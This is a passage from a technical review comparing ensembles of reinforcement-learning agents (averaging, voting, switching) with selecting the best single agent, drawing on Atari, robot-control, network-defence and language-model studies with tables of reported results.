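Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - a^*)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 + (\bar a - a^*)^2 + 2(\bar a - a^*)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)$$

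The last sum is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994:

$$(\bar a - a^*)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - a^*)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread around that average. The spread cannot be negative, so averaging never gives a higher squared error than the members' mean, and it gives a lower one whenever members disagree. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result for weighted averages. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to yes-or-no forecasts by several AI models and notes that versions of it hold for other measures of error.

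The identity does not guarantee that the average will beat the best member. Suppose three agents have errors of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. Their mean squared error is 0.07 and their spread is 0.06, so the average has a squared error of 0.01. Its error is +0.1, which only ties with the best member. If the second agent's error were +0.2 instead, the average would have an error of about +0.23 and the best member would win.

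Averaging pays off when errors point in different directions. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give the expected squared error of an average of $k$ predictions whose errors each have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + \rho(k-1)\big)$$

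With five independent members, the typical error of the average is 45% of $\sigma$. It is 77% if the correlation between members' errors is 0.5 and 96% if the correlation is 0.9. The best single agent beats the average only if its typical error is below these values, so at a correlation of 0.9 it needs to be only slightly better than the other members. The formula assumes that errors have mean zero, and averaging does not reduce an error that every member makes in the same direction, such as always pushing too hard.

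Lindenberg and colleagues apply the formula to agents that estimate the value of each available action. Their ensemble averages these estimates and takes the action with the highest average. They expect averaging to help less as the agents converge on the same policy during training. It may still help if the agents settle on different imperfect policies, as seemed to happen with their deliberately small networks on a lunar-landing task.

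Averaging values and counting votes can lead to different actions. Suppose two agents each estimate a return of 60 for going left and 50 for going right, while a third estimates 20 for left and 90 for right. Voting picks left, two to one, but averaging picks right, with a mean of 63 against 47. Averaging helps here if the third agent has learned about a danger on the left, but hurts if its critic merely overestimates the return on the right.

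### When good plans do not combine

The identity measures distance from a single best action. This works well for a pendulum near the upright position, where a small error in torque does little harm and a larger one does more. But a pendulum hanging at rest can start its swing in either direction. Suppose two agents can each swing it up alone, but one starts with a full push to the left and the other with a full push to the right. Their average torque is zero, so the pendulum stays at rest.

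The same problem arises when a robot has to go around an obstacle. If one agent steers left and another steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into the obstacle. Measured by squared error, the average may be closer to each agent's command than the other agent's command is, but only the original commands avoid a collision.

Changing the weights in the average doesn't remove the problem. Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, put two paths in the same class if one can be bent into the other without touching a barrier, so passing left and passing right belong to different classes. They prove that a continuous change in a policy's parameters changes its path continuously, provided that the policy and the environment respond continuously.

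The weight on each agent is such a parameter. As the weight shifts from the left-passing agent to the right-passing one, the path must at some point hit the obstacle or miss the goal. Cao and colleagues studied retraining a single policy, not averaging, but their argument also applies to averaging. Their barriers can be any states with a large penalty, not just physical obstacles.

A vote always chooses an action that some member proposed, so it avoids impossible compromises at any single moment. But it can still mix incompatible plans over time. For example, a roundabout might have three exits that all lead to the goal, with each of three agents trained to take a different one. At every exit, two agents vote to drive on, so the ensemble circles forever, even though each agent alone would have reached the goal.

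Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, analyses how agents get caught in loops in small grid worlds. When neither the agent nor the environment acts randomly, each square leads to exactly one next square, so any path that misses the goal must end with the agent stuck in place or going round in a loop. The same is true when several such agents vote on each move with a fixed rule for ties, but the vote may produce loops that no single agent has.

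Dash defines *local goal support* as the share of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps into it. If this share is zero, an agent that starts outside the goal cannot reach it. In the roundabout, each member turns off at one exit in three, but the vote never does, so its local goal support is zero. Dash did not test votes, but a team could use this check on a voted policy in any environment with few enough states to list.

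### States that no member knows

An ensemble may also reach states from which its members cannot continue. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested how well one agent takes over from another. They trained ten agents with each of several algorithms on four simulated bodies. For each agent, they recorded 200 episodes, kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each of those episodes. Another agent then had to continue from those states without falling.

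The table gives failure rates when agents continued from their own states and when they took over from agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds.

| Body | PPO, own states | PPO, another seed's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another seed's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
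| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The best humanoid agents visited almost completely separate sets of states, even when they came from the same algorithm. Each balanced its upper body in its own posture, so an agent taking over from another first had to move the body into a posture it had learned. The four-legged Ant is harder to tip over, and its agents took over from each other with little trouble.

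These results suggest that voting would work poorly on bodies that are difficult to control. In a state from one PPO agent's path, that agent can continue, but each of the other four would fail about 82% of the time. If those failures are independent, at least three of the five agents would be unable to continue alone in 84% of such states. The agents differ, but a vote needs most of them to be right in the same state. Averaging two agents' actions may also produce a posture between theirs that neither has practised.

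The test is harsher than a vote in some ways, because control switches abruptly between agents mid-episode. An ensemble's members act together from the start and might correct one another before the body reaches a dangerous posture. Lan and colleagues tested single agents, so their experiment does not show how often an ensemble would fall. Drawing one agent per episode avoids the problem, since no agent takes over from another.

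Changing how agents are trained can also reduce the problem. Lan and colleagues found that an agent took over more successfully when some of its training started from states other agents had reached, and that using more of these agents helped more. To avoid training extra agents, they also tried restarting an agent from states it had reached earlier itself. This cut SAC's failure rate after takeovers to less than a third in most settings.

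### When some members are broken

Failed runs do more damage to an ensemble than to selection. If 30% of runs fail, as with PPO on the pendulum, the chance that a vote of five has at least three broken members is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} = 16\%$$

The 16% risk with voting is lower than the 30% risk of deploying one random run but far higher than the 0.24% risk with selection. The 16% figure is somewhat too high if broken agents choose different wrong actions, because the working agents could then win with fewer than half the votes.

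Averaging is more sensitive because even one broken agent shifts the result, and 83% of all groups of five contain at least one. If four agents output a torque of +1 and a broken one outputs −1, the ensemble applies only +0.6, which may be too weak to swing the rod up. A quick test to remove failed runs before forming the ensemble avoids most of this damage.

### Do agents fail in the same places?

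Whether a vote beats the best single agent depends largely on how much the voting agents' errors overlap, and there is little direct evidence of this overlap for agents that differ only in their seeds. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) come fairly close in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They looked at where agents failed in three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving an underpowered car up a hill. For each task, they trained agents with three different algorithms and tested them from up to 100,000 starting conditions.

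In each task, agents from all three algorithms had clusters of failures where the task is hardest, such as landings that begin with a strong sideways push. Other failures were scattered. Lin and colleagues also used other agents to check that the failures were avoidable, so the clusters are not simply starting conditions that no agent could handle.

If agents from different algorithms fail in similar regions, agents from different seeds of one algorithm probably do too, since they have even more in common. But Lin and colleagues did not compare seeds. They also judged the similarity between algorithms from plots, without counting how many starting conditions made several agents fail. Their method deliberately tests hard regions first, which may make the clusters of failures look denser than they are.

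*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) counts the episodes in which two robot-control configurations both failed. In each, GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose AI model, controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 510 episodes of 26 tasks. The model could hand control to a trained robot policy, which was π0.5 in one configuration and InternW0-Δ in the other. The first configuration failed in 241 episodes, the second in 226, and both failed in 164.

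If the failures had been unrelated, both configurations would have failed in about 107 episodes ($241 \times 226 / 510$). The overlap is therefore large, but task difficulty explains all of it. Yao and colleagues calculated that the two configurations would have 168 joint failures if they failed independently within each task. Both struggled with the same tasks, but within a task, when one configuration failed in a scene, the other was no more likely to fail in that scene.

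On the four tasks that required the most precision, both configurations failed in 65 of 80 episodes. Voting helps least in such cases because most members are wrong. On easier tasks, combining the configurations looks more promising because their failures were nearly independent within each task. In the 164 episodes where both failed, the same kind of incident decided the outcome in only 58, so one configuration might sometimes have got past the moment that defeated the other.

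This is weak evidence about seeds because the two configurations were not reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in their seed. Both used the same AI model and instructions, which could make their failures more alike than those of separately trained agents. But their robot policies differed in design, which could make their failures less alike than those of agents trained from two seeds.

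In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the kinds of mistake that code-writing models made depended more on the training set-up than on the seed. The 32-billion-parameter model exceeded its resource limits on 17.3% of hard problems when trained with a strict filter on the training tests, and on 8.7% without the filter. The standard deviations across three seeds were only 1.3 and 0.9 points. Models trained with different seeds tended to fail in similar ways, but these figures don't show whether they failed on the same problems.

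Cowling found that almost all of ten Diffusion Policy models, two seeds for each of five amounts of data, rarely started moving the robot arm. Cowling then cut the pause at the start of the human demonstrations, and new models trained on the shortened versions did start. A vote among the original ten would have kept the arm still, because the fault was in the data they all shared.

Dash's grid-world results suggest the opposite. Twenty seeds with identical settings had success rates from 26% to 67%, and their policies took very different routes through the same squares. One agent might therefore succeed where another gets stuck, though Dash did not count how often this happened. The average success rate was only 44%, so in many cases most of the voting agents might choose the wrong direction.

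A team can measure how much its agents' failures overlap by testing every agent from the same starting positions. If two agents each fail from 100 of 1,000 positions, and their failures are independent, both would fail from about 10 of the same positions. Sixty shared failures would mean that the agents mostly struggle with the same positions, so voting could correct far fewer failures. This count is only a rough guide, because a vote combines individual decisions, and two agents that fail from the same position may make their mistakes at different moments.

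## What happened when combined agents were tested against single ones?

Whether a combination looks good in an experiment depends on which single agent it is compared with. Suppose a vote among the five pendulum agents, whose expected returns are 900, 880, 850, 820 and 0, earns 860. That is 170 points above the average member and 10 above the median member, but 40 below the best.

Combined agents should be compared with the best single agent, chosen on separate episodes, because a team could deploy that agent alone. Experiments rarely include this comparison. For example, *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Song, Suganthan and colleagues (2023), puts the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning at up to 20%, but does not report how ensembles compare with their own best members.

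### Learning to balance a pole from recordings

Early experiments combined different algorithms. In *Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Wiering and van Hasselt had five algorithms learn from the same experience in small mazes and then combined their choices. Majority voting did better than any of the five algorithms alone. The comparison used each algorithm's average result, so voting did not necessarily beat the best single run.

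Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined networks trained with the same algorithm. The task was to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing left, right or not at all, while random forces disturbed the cart. The networks learned only from recordings of random pushes, in which the pole fell after about six steps. Hans and Udluft made 50 data sets of each size and counted a policy as successful if it could repeatedly balance the pole for 3,000 steps.

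| Policy | 25 recorded episodes | 50 recorded episodes | 100 recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 48% | 40% | 74% |
| Vote of 5 | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Vote of 20 | 68% | 74% | 96% |
| Averaged value estimates of 20 | 68% | 70% | 100% |
| Vote of 40, two network designs | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| Averaged value estimates of 40, two designs | 66% | 80% | 88% |

With 50 recorded episodes, a vote of five networks succeeded almost twice as often as one network, even though most single networks failed. A network that eventually drops the pole still chooses well in most situations, and the others can outvote it in the few where it doesn't. If a vote needed three members that could each balance the pole alone, and the networks failed independently, it would have succeeded only 32% of the time.

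Voting and averaging did about equally well when all networks had the same standard design. When Hans and Udluft mixed this design with a much deeper one, voting did better in all 12 comparisons. They suggest that the two designs produced value estimates on different scales, and that one very bad estimate can dominate an average but counts as only one vote.

The vote of five networks was compared with a typical single network, and the best of the five might well have beaten it. If five networks trained on the same data set succeeded or failed independently, at least one would succeed on 96%, 92% and over 99% of data sets, depending on the number of recorded episodes. The vote succeeded on 56%, 76% and 86%, respectively. The higher figures are upper limits, because networks that learn from the same poor recordings tend to fail together, but the gap is large, and a few trials in a simulator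 would identify a network that works.

Hans and Udluft considered a different situation, in which a team has recordings but cannot safely try out its policies. They found that a network's prediction error on unused recordings was not a good enough guide to the quality of its policy. Without a usable score, the team cannot reliably pick the best policy, but it can still combine the policies by voting, which doesn't require scores.

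The same reasoning led to work on gas turbines, where a bad policy could damage the hardware. Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 policies independently for a simulated turbine and 25 for a pole swing-up. Because the actions were continuous, they replaced the majority vote with a search for the proposal that had the most similar proposals around it. For each proposed action $a_i$, they calculated

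$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2}{r^2}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of policies and $r$ sets how close two actions must be to support each other. The ensemble takes the action with the highest $d_i$. If 15 policies propose almost the same push to the left and ten propose almost the same push to the right, it pushes left with full force instead of averaging the two.

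Duell and Udluft built 500 ensembles, each combining the 25 policies from one stage of training. All controlled the turbine reliably, and all swung the pole up, although some did so late or unsteadily. Many single policies did much worse. Because the ensembles came from successive stages of the same 25 runs, they amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests.

All the methods Duell and Udluft tested for combining policies, including plain averaging, gave similar results. Averaging can make opposite pushes cancel out, but this evidently did not happen often enough to matter, even on a swing-up task. They compared the ensembles with the whole range of single policies, not with the best one.

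### Five runs against their joint policy in Atari games

Lindenberg and colleagues independently trained five agents on the lunar-landing task, each with a small network of three 16-unit layers. The joint policy, which averages the agents' value estimates, landed the spacecraft better than the typical single agent, which was again the baseline.

They also trained five agents on each of five Atari games, for 40 million frames per agent, and compared the joint policy with the average of the same five agents. These results say more about the best member than they seem to, because the paper gives confidence intervals for the averages. Among $n$ numbers with average $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the largest cannot exceed

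$$\bar x + \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}\,s$$

For five agents with a standard 95% interval of $\bar x \pm h$, this limit is $\bar x + 1.44h$. The table compares it with the score of the joint policy.

| Game | Average agent | Upper limit for the best agent | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 12,998 | 17,400 | 39,413 |
| Berzerk | 795 | 863 | 890 |
| Space Invaders | 1,429 | 1,560 | 1,850 |
| Breakout | 444 | 507 | 515 |
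| Kung-Fu Master | 27,984 | 30,500 | 25,826 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the joint policy must have beaten every member by a wide margin. It probably did so in Berzerk and Breakout too, but that depends on how Lindenberg and colleagues calculated their intervals. The upper limits on members' scores are based on the assumption that they used the t-distribution, the usual choice for five runs. If they used the normal distribution, the limits would rise to 891 in Berzerk and 534 in Breakout, slightly above the joint policy's scores. In Kung-Fu Master, the joint policy did worse than the average member.

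This is some of the best evidence for combining agents trained from different seeds, but it covers only one joint policy per game. Each score is the highest of about 100 evaluations during training. The winner's curse therefore inflates the scores of both single agents and joint policies, but it cannot explain a threefold difference in Asterix.

Lindenberg and colleagues also tried training each agent on the five agents' pooled predictions. Single agents trained this way scored an average of 958 in Berzerk and 546 in Breakout, higher than the joint policy of the separately trained agents. In those games, a team could have deployed only one agent and still had the benefit of the ensemble.

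### A near-tie with the best agent

In a more recent Atari experiment, *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong*, Song, Hao and colleagues (2025) use the best single agent as the baseline. They trained DQN agents on 13 games, varying only the seed. The paper is mainly about a method for switching between agents, but it also tests five simple ways of combining them, repeating each experiment five times.

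| Way of combining | Games above the best agent | Games below |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 | 8 |
| Rank vote (each agent ranks all actions) | 6 | 6 |
| Adding action probabilities | 6 | 7 |
| Adding Boltzmann probabilities | 6 | 7 |
| Multiplying Boltzmann probabilities | 8 | 5 |

Boltzmann probabilities give actions with higher estimated values a higher chance of being chosen. Multiplying the members' probabilities favours actions that are reasonably likely under every member, because a very low probability from one member can rule an action out.

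The combinations won 31 of the 65 comparisons, lost 33 and tied one. The majority vote differed from the best single agent by clearly more than chance would explain in only one of its 13 comparisons, Ms. Pac-Man, where the single agent averaged 874 points and the vote 442.

This result may not apply to voting in general. The agents trained for at most 500,000 steps and were still weak. In Breakout, the best one averaged 4.2 points, whereas agents in Clary and colleagues' experiments averaged about 209. Voting can lower performance when most members choose badly. The comparison may also slightly favour the single agent. If Song, Hao and colleagues chose the best agent using the same episodes they reported, part of its score is luck.

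### Five actors that learn from shared experience

Most of the agents described so far were trained separately and combined only afterwards, but other systems train their members as a group. *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Januszewski, Olko and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, ED2, which has five actors (policy networks), each with its own critics. ED2 picks one actor at random to control each training episode, but all five learn from the shared record of those episodes. After training, ED2 averages the actors' outputs.

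Januszewski and colleagues compared ED2 with Streamlined Off-Policy (SOP), the single-agent algorithm it builds on. They ran each method with 30 seeds on four standard tasks and seven on harder versions with delayed or sparse rewards. Delayed rewards arrive only every ten steps, and sparse rewards for moving forward begin only after the body has covered a certain distance. The table shows median returns for SOP, then ED2.

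| Body | Standard rewards | Delayed rewards | Sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,350 / 3,512 | 2,990 / 3,315 | 2,798 / 3,397 |
| Walker | 5,458 / 6,222 | 4,907 / 5,940 | 4,830 / 5,936 |
| Ant | 5,507 / 6,862 | 4,216 / 3,611 | 5,573 / 5,466 |
| Humanoid | 6,456 / 7,307 | 770 / 3,823 | 5,433 / 7,438 |

ED2 had the higher median in 10 of the 12 cases and lost on two versions of Ant. Its results also varied less, both between episodes and between the 30 training runs. On Humanoid, a trained ED2 agent's returns varied between episodes by about 1% of their average, compared with up to 11% for the other methods.

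ED2 changes training as well as deployment, so these gains do not show that averaging beats selection. SOP explores by adding random noise to its actions, and ED2 does not. When Januszewski and colleagues removed the noise from SOP, its performance on Ant improved substantially without any ensemble. Giving all five actors the same critic made ED2 much worse, probably because the actors became too similar to explore well. When the finished ensemble took the action with the highest estimated value instead of averaging, it performed about as well.

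ED2's baseline is also a median SOP run. A team could have trained five SOP agents and kept the best, though this would have taken five times as many simulator steps.

### The curse of diversity

Shared training can also harm the members. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten agents on 55 Atari games. As in ED2, one member controlled each episode and all members learned from the shared experience. The baseline was a single agent trained with Double DQN on the same total amount of play.

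After training, the team tested each group of ten agents in two ways. In one, a randomly drawn member played each episode, which measures the quality of the individual agents. In the other, all ten voted on every action. The team ran a similar comparison with SAC agents on four simulated bodies, averaging the agents' actions instead of having them vote.

In most of the Atari games and on three of the four bodies, the individual ensemble members did worse than an agent trained alone. Voting or averaging recovered much of the loss, and often all of it, but in some tasks the ensemble still did worse than the single agent. In most games where the vote beat the single agent, the individual members were clearly worse than that agent, so the gain came from the vote, although earlier papers had credited wider exploration by a group of agents.

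Lin, D'Oro and colleagues suspected that members performed worse because each generated only a tenth of its own training data. An agent that overrates an action normally tries it, gets a poor result and corrects its estimate. If other agents control nine episodes out of ten, it has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

To isolate this cause, they trained pairs of agents on exactly the same batches of data. In each pair, an active agent controlled 90% of the episodes and a passive agent controlled the other 10%. The passive agent was like one member of a group of ten, except that the rest of its data came from one agent instead of nine. Because both agents learned from the same data, any gap between them had to come from the difference in how much of that data each had generated and from the difficulty of learning from another agent's behaviour, not from the range of situations in the data.

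The passive agents did much worse than the active ones. This gap was about as large as the one between ensemble members and agents trained alone, so passive learning is enough to explain the members' weakness. The two gaps also tended to be large in the same games.

The ensemble members did better than the passive agents, even though their data came from a larger number of other agents. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues infer that the wider variety of situations probably helped, but the lack of self-generated data hurt more.

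The obvious remedies worked only in part. Storing more past experience narrowed the gap on Humanoid and Walker but not on Ant, and made little difference in most of the Atari games tested. The main experiments on simulated bodies stored less experience than usual to make the problem easier to see, so they may overstate how much it matters in practice. Using fewer members, or having them share some network layers, made individual agents better but also more alike, so voting helped less.

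A more promising remedy was to have each member also learn the other members' value estimates. This improved the individual agents, and a vote among them beat both the ordinary ensemble and the single agent.

An ensemble whose members share data can therefore perform worse than a single agent, even when voting helps. This is weak evidence about five agents trained separately, because each one generates all the data it learns from. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues did not compare their ensembles with the best of ten separate runs.

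### Agents that differ by design

The clearest case of an ensemble beating its best member comes from network defence. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) describe their entry in a public competition where an agent protects a simulated company network from an attacker. A perfect defence scores 0, and every loss lowers the score, as do some repairs. Their ensemble of seven PPO agents took the action with the most votes. In a tie, agents with better test scores counted for more.

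The team built five such ensembles, with seven or eight members each, and published the members' scores. The same agent was the best member of every ensemble, with a score of −72.7. The ensembles scored between −58.7 and −60.2, so voting removed nearly a fifth of the best agent's losses. All five did about equally well, so the gain cannot be explained by a lucky choice of ensemble. If anything, the winner's curse would make the best member look too strong and so understate the gain from voting.

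An ensemble can score well by voting even when some of its members are weak. One ensemble of eight agents scored −60.2, although its members averaged −136 and included agents that scored −118, −126 and −474.

Besides their seeds, these agents differed in their training settings and in how often they had faced each of the competition's two main attackers, so some had probably learned to handle one attacker better than the other. Combining agents that differ only in their seeds may help less.

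Wolk and colleagues then changed the network without retraining the agents. Their comparison included a large ensemble combining all five smaller ensembles, and two single agents that belonged to no ensemble. One single agent came from a search over PPO's settings, and the other trained against a sequence of different attackers and game lengths.

| Network | Vote of 7 | Vote of 5 ensembles | Tuned PPO agent | Agent trained in sequence |
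|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −58.6 | −57.1 | −73.4 | −69.9 |
| Four user computers swapped | −147.2 | −166.2 | −95.2 | −131.9 |
| Two servers swapped | −183.6 | −172.3 | −165.6 | −132.4 |
| More routes for the attacker | −74.1 | −71.2 | −74.3 | −87.6 |

In both networks with swapped machines, the ensembles did worse than both single agents. Each agent had learned facts about particular machines, such as which decoys work on them, and a majority with the same outdated knowledge will outvote any member that happens to choose the right action. Wolk and colleagues consider extra attack routes a more realistic change than swapped machines, and there the ensembles still did better than both single agents, though only slightly better than the tuned one. They did not test the individual members in the altered networks, so it is unclear whether voting itself made the ensembles more fragile.

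Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, trained agents on small benchmark tasks such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. All the agents learned from the same random driving, but each received extra reward based on a different hint, such as that moving towards the goal is good. A rank vote did at least as well as the agent with the best hint. Voting therefore means the designer doesn't need to find out which hint is best, but the result is not evidence about seeds because the agents were given different rewards.

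The gain from voting is harder to judge in a car factory's paint shop. *Heuristic Algorithm-based Action Masking Reinforcement Learning (HAAM-RL) with Ensemble Inference Method* (Choi, Rho and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler that reorders cars so that the painting line changes colour less often. The scheduler combines models with different settings and reward formulas. It takes an action if enough of the models, about four in ten, agree on it. Otherwise, it adds up the models' preferences and takes the action with the highest total.

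Over 30 simulated scenarios of 100 cars each, the scheduler lowered the average number of colour changes from 34.4 to 29.6, a reduction of 14%. The paper reports 16% because it divides the reduction by the new average instead of the old one. It compares the scheduler with a hand-written rule, not a trained agent.

The paper's summary of successive experiments suggests that voting may have helped. The improvement over the rule, by the paper's formula, was 5% before the team introduced an ensemble and 12% to 16% afterwards. But the project ran about 100 experiments, and the summary does not show whether the models also changed when voting began. Choi and colleagues tried combining models because they noticed that those with worse averages sometimes won in particular scenarios. They do not report how the best single model compares with the vote.

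### Language models that can vote with themselves

A language model's answers are partly random, so researchers can ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. An ensemble therefore has to do better than a single agent whose answers are combined this way.

Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) made this comparison in *Adapter Thickets*, using four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, by rewarding correct answers to 2,000 mathematics problems. They either trained one adapter on all the problems or divided the problems among 2, 4, 8 or 16 adapters, keeping the total amount of training the same. For each method, they then took a vote among 160 answers per test question. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct, averaged over three seeds.

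| Model | Untrained | One adapter, fully trained | One adapter, stopped early | Eight adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.3% | 51.6% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8% | 59.0% | 63.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 51.5% | 56.8% | 57.8% |

Full training improved the accuracy of individual answers on every model, but it also made the wrong answers more alike. On Llama, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 early in training to 0.46 at the end. The vote's accuracy peaked at 58.5% a quarter of the way through training and then fell to 51.5%.

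The groups of adapters beat the fully trained adapter in all 16 combinations of model and group size, by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Much of this lead came from avoiding overtraining. The groups won ten comparisons, lost five and tied one against a single adapter trained only as long as each group member, with an average lead of 0.3 points. They did better with eight or 16 members than with two or four.

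Picking a good checkpoint would have worked about as well. The single adapter's best checkpoint averaged 61.6% across the four models, and the best group size averaged 61.5%. Both figures are slightly too high because the checkpoint and group size were chosen using the test results.

Williams and colleagues did not compare the groups with their best member or test a vote among several fully trained adapters. A team with five finished runs would need both comparisons. But their results show that accuracy on single answers can be a poor guide for choosing a model when the final answer will be decided by a vote among several of that model's answers.

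### The comparisons side by side

In the last column of the table, "best member" means the agent with the highest reported score. None of these experiments clearly used an agent chosen on episodes separate from those used for the reported scores.

| Study | Baseline | Result of combining | Best member beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiering and van Hasselt | Average result of each algorithm | Majority vote ahead of all five | Best algorithm yes, best run not tested |
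| Hans and Udluft | Typical single network | Vote of five succeeded on 56–86% of data sets, against 40–74% | Not tested |
| Duell and Udluft | All single policies | No ensemble failed outright | Not tested |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Agents with different hints | At least as good as the best hint | Matched or beaten |
| Lindenberg and colleagues | Average of the same five runs | Ahead in four of five Atari games | Yes in two games, probably in two more, no in one |
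| Januszewski and colleagues | Median run of a single-agent algorithm | Higher median in 10 of 12 cases | Not tested |
| Wolk and colleagues | Every member | About −59, against −72.7 for the best | Yes, on the original network |
| Lin, D'Oro and colleagues | One agent with the same amount of data | Voting recovered much of the members' loss, but not in every task | Not tested |
| Choi and colleagues | Hand-written rule | 14% fewer colour changes | Not tested |
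| Song, Hao and colleagues | Best single agent | Majority vote ahead in 5 of 13 games | No overall advantage |
| Williams and colleagues | One adapter, fully trained or stopped early | Ahead in 16 of 16 and 10 of 16 comparisons | Not tested |

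## What is gained by keeping several agents and choosing among them during use?

Selection picks one agent before anyone knows which situations it will meet. *Switching* postpones that choice by keeping several agents and choosing one to act in each episode or situation. For example, agent A might succeed in only 80% of real use because it slips on wet floors, and agent B in 97% because it fails in a different situation. A robot that could recognise wet floors would always succeed by using B there and A everywhere else.

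If $V_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from starting situation $s$, a perfect choice for each episode earns

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_i V_i(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_i(s)\big]$$

The right side is the expected return of the best single agent. The two sides are equal only if one agent is best in every situation that occurs.

Switching between agents can work when only one of them is good, provided there is a way to identify it, whereas a vote usually requires most of its members to be right. If two agents each fail from 100 of 1,000 starting positions, perfect switching fails from 60 positions if they share 60 of those failures, but from only ten if they share ten. Switching does worse in practice because the choice depends on estimates, and because an agent may be unable to continue from where another left off.

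### Taking the action that any critic rates highest

One way to choose is to compare the members' critics. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Returns here are discounted, which means that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The combined agent takes the action with the highest value under any member:

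$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with exact values this agent is at least as good as every member, in every situation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

They call this result *generalized policy improvement*. It extends a theorem by Richard Bellman, who showed the same for an agent that acts only on its own values.

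To see why it holds, write $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ for the highest value any member gives to an action. Suppose the agent takes action $a$, uses the combined rule for one more step, and then lets the member with the highest value act for the rest of the episode. Its expected return is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\Big] \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

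where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next situation. The inequality holds for every member $i$, because the maximum on the left also covers the action that member $i$ would take. One step of the combined rule therefore never lowers the expected return. The same argument applies to a second step, a third and so on. As the handover moves further into the future, discounting shrinks its effect to nothing, and what remains is the value of always using the combined rule.

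The combined agent can also outperform all its members. Suppose an episode consists of situation X followed by situation Y, and the right action in each earns 500 points while the wrong one earns nothing. Agent A is right only in X and agent B only in Y, so each earns 500. Ignoring discounting, B's critic rates the right action in X at 1,000 and the wrong one at 500, because B would earn another 500 in Y after either action. A's critic rates the same actions at 500 and 0. In Y, both critics rate the right action at 500 and the wrong one at 0. Both critics therefore rate the right action higher in each situation, so the combined agent chooses it both times and earns 1,000.

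The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the critics are exact. In the example, B could use its own exact critic to find and correct its mistake in X without A. Trained agents already mostly follow their critics, and their remaining mistakes tend to be ones their critics don't detect.

If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, Barreto and colleagues' guarantee weakens to

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

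With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $200\epsilon$. A pendulum agent earns at most 1 point per step, so its discounted return cannot exceed 100. An error of 0.5 produces a penalty that large, which leaves no guarantee. This is a worst case, and the same penalty applies to a single agent that acts on its own inexact critic. But $\epsilon$ must cover the largest error in any member's critic, so adding members can raise it but not lower it.

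### An overestimate can decide every step

The rule selects the highest value estimate across all critics and actions, so it favours overestimates. The winner's curse therefore returns, now affecting every step instead of a single choice before deployment.

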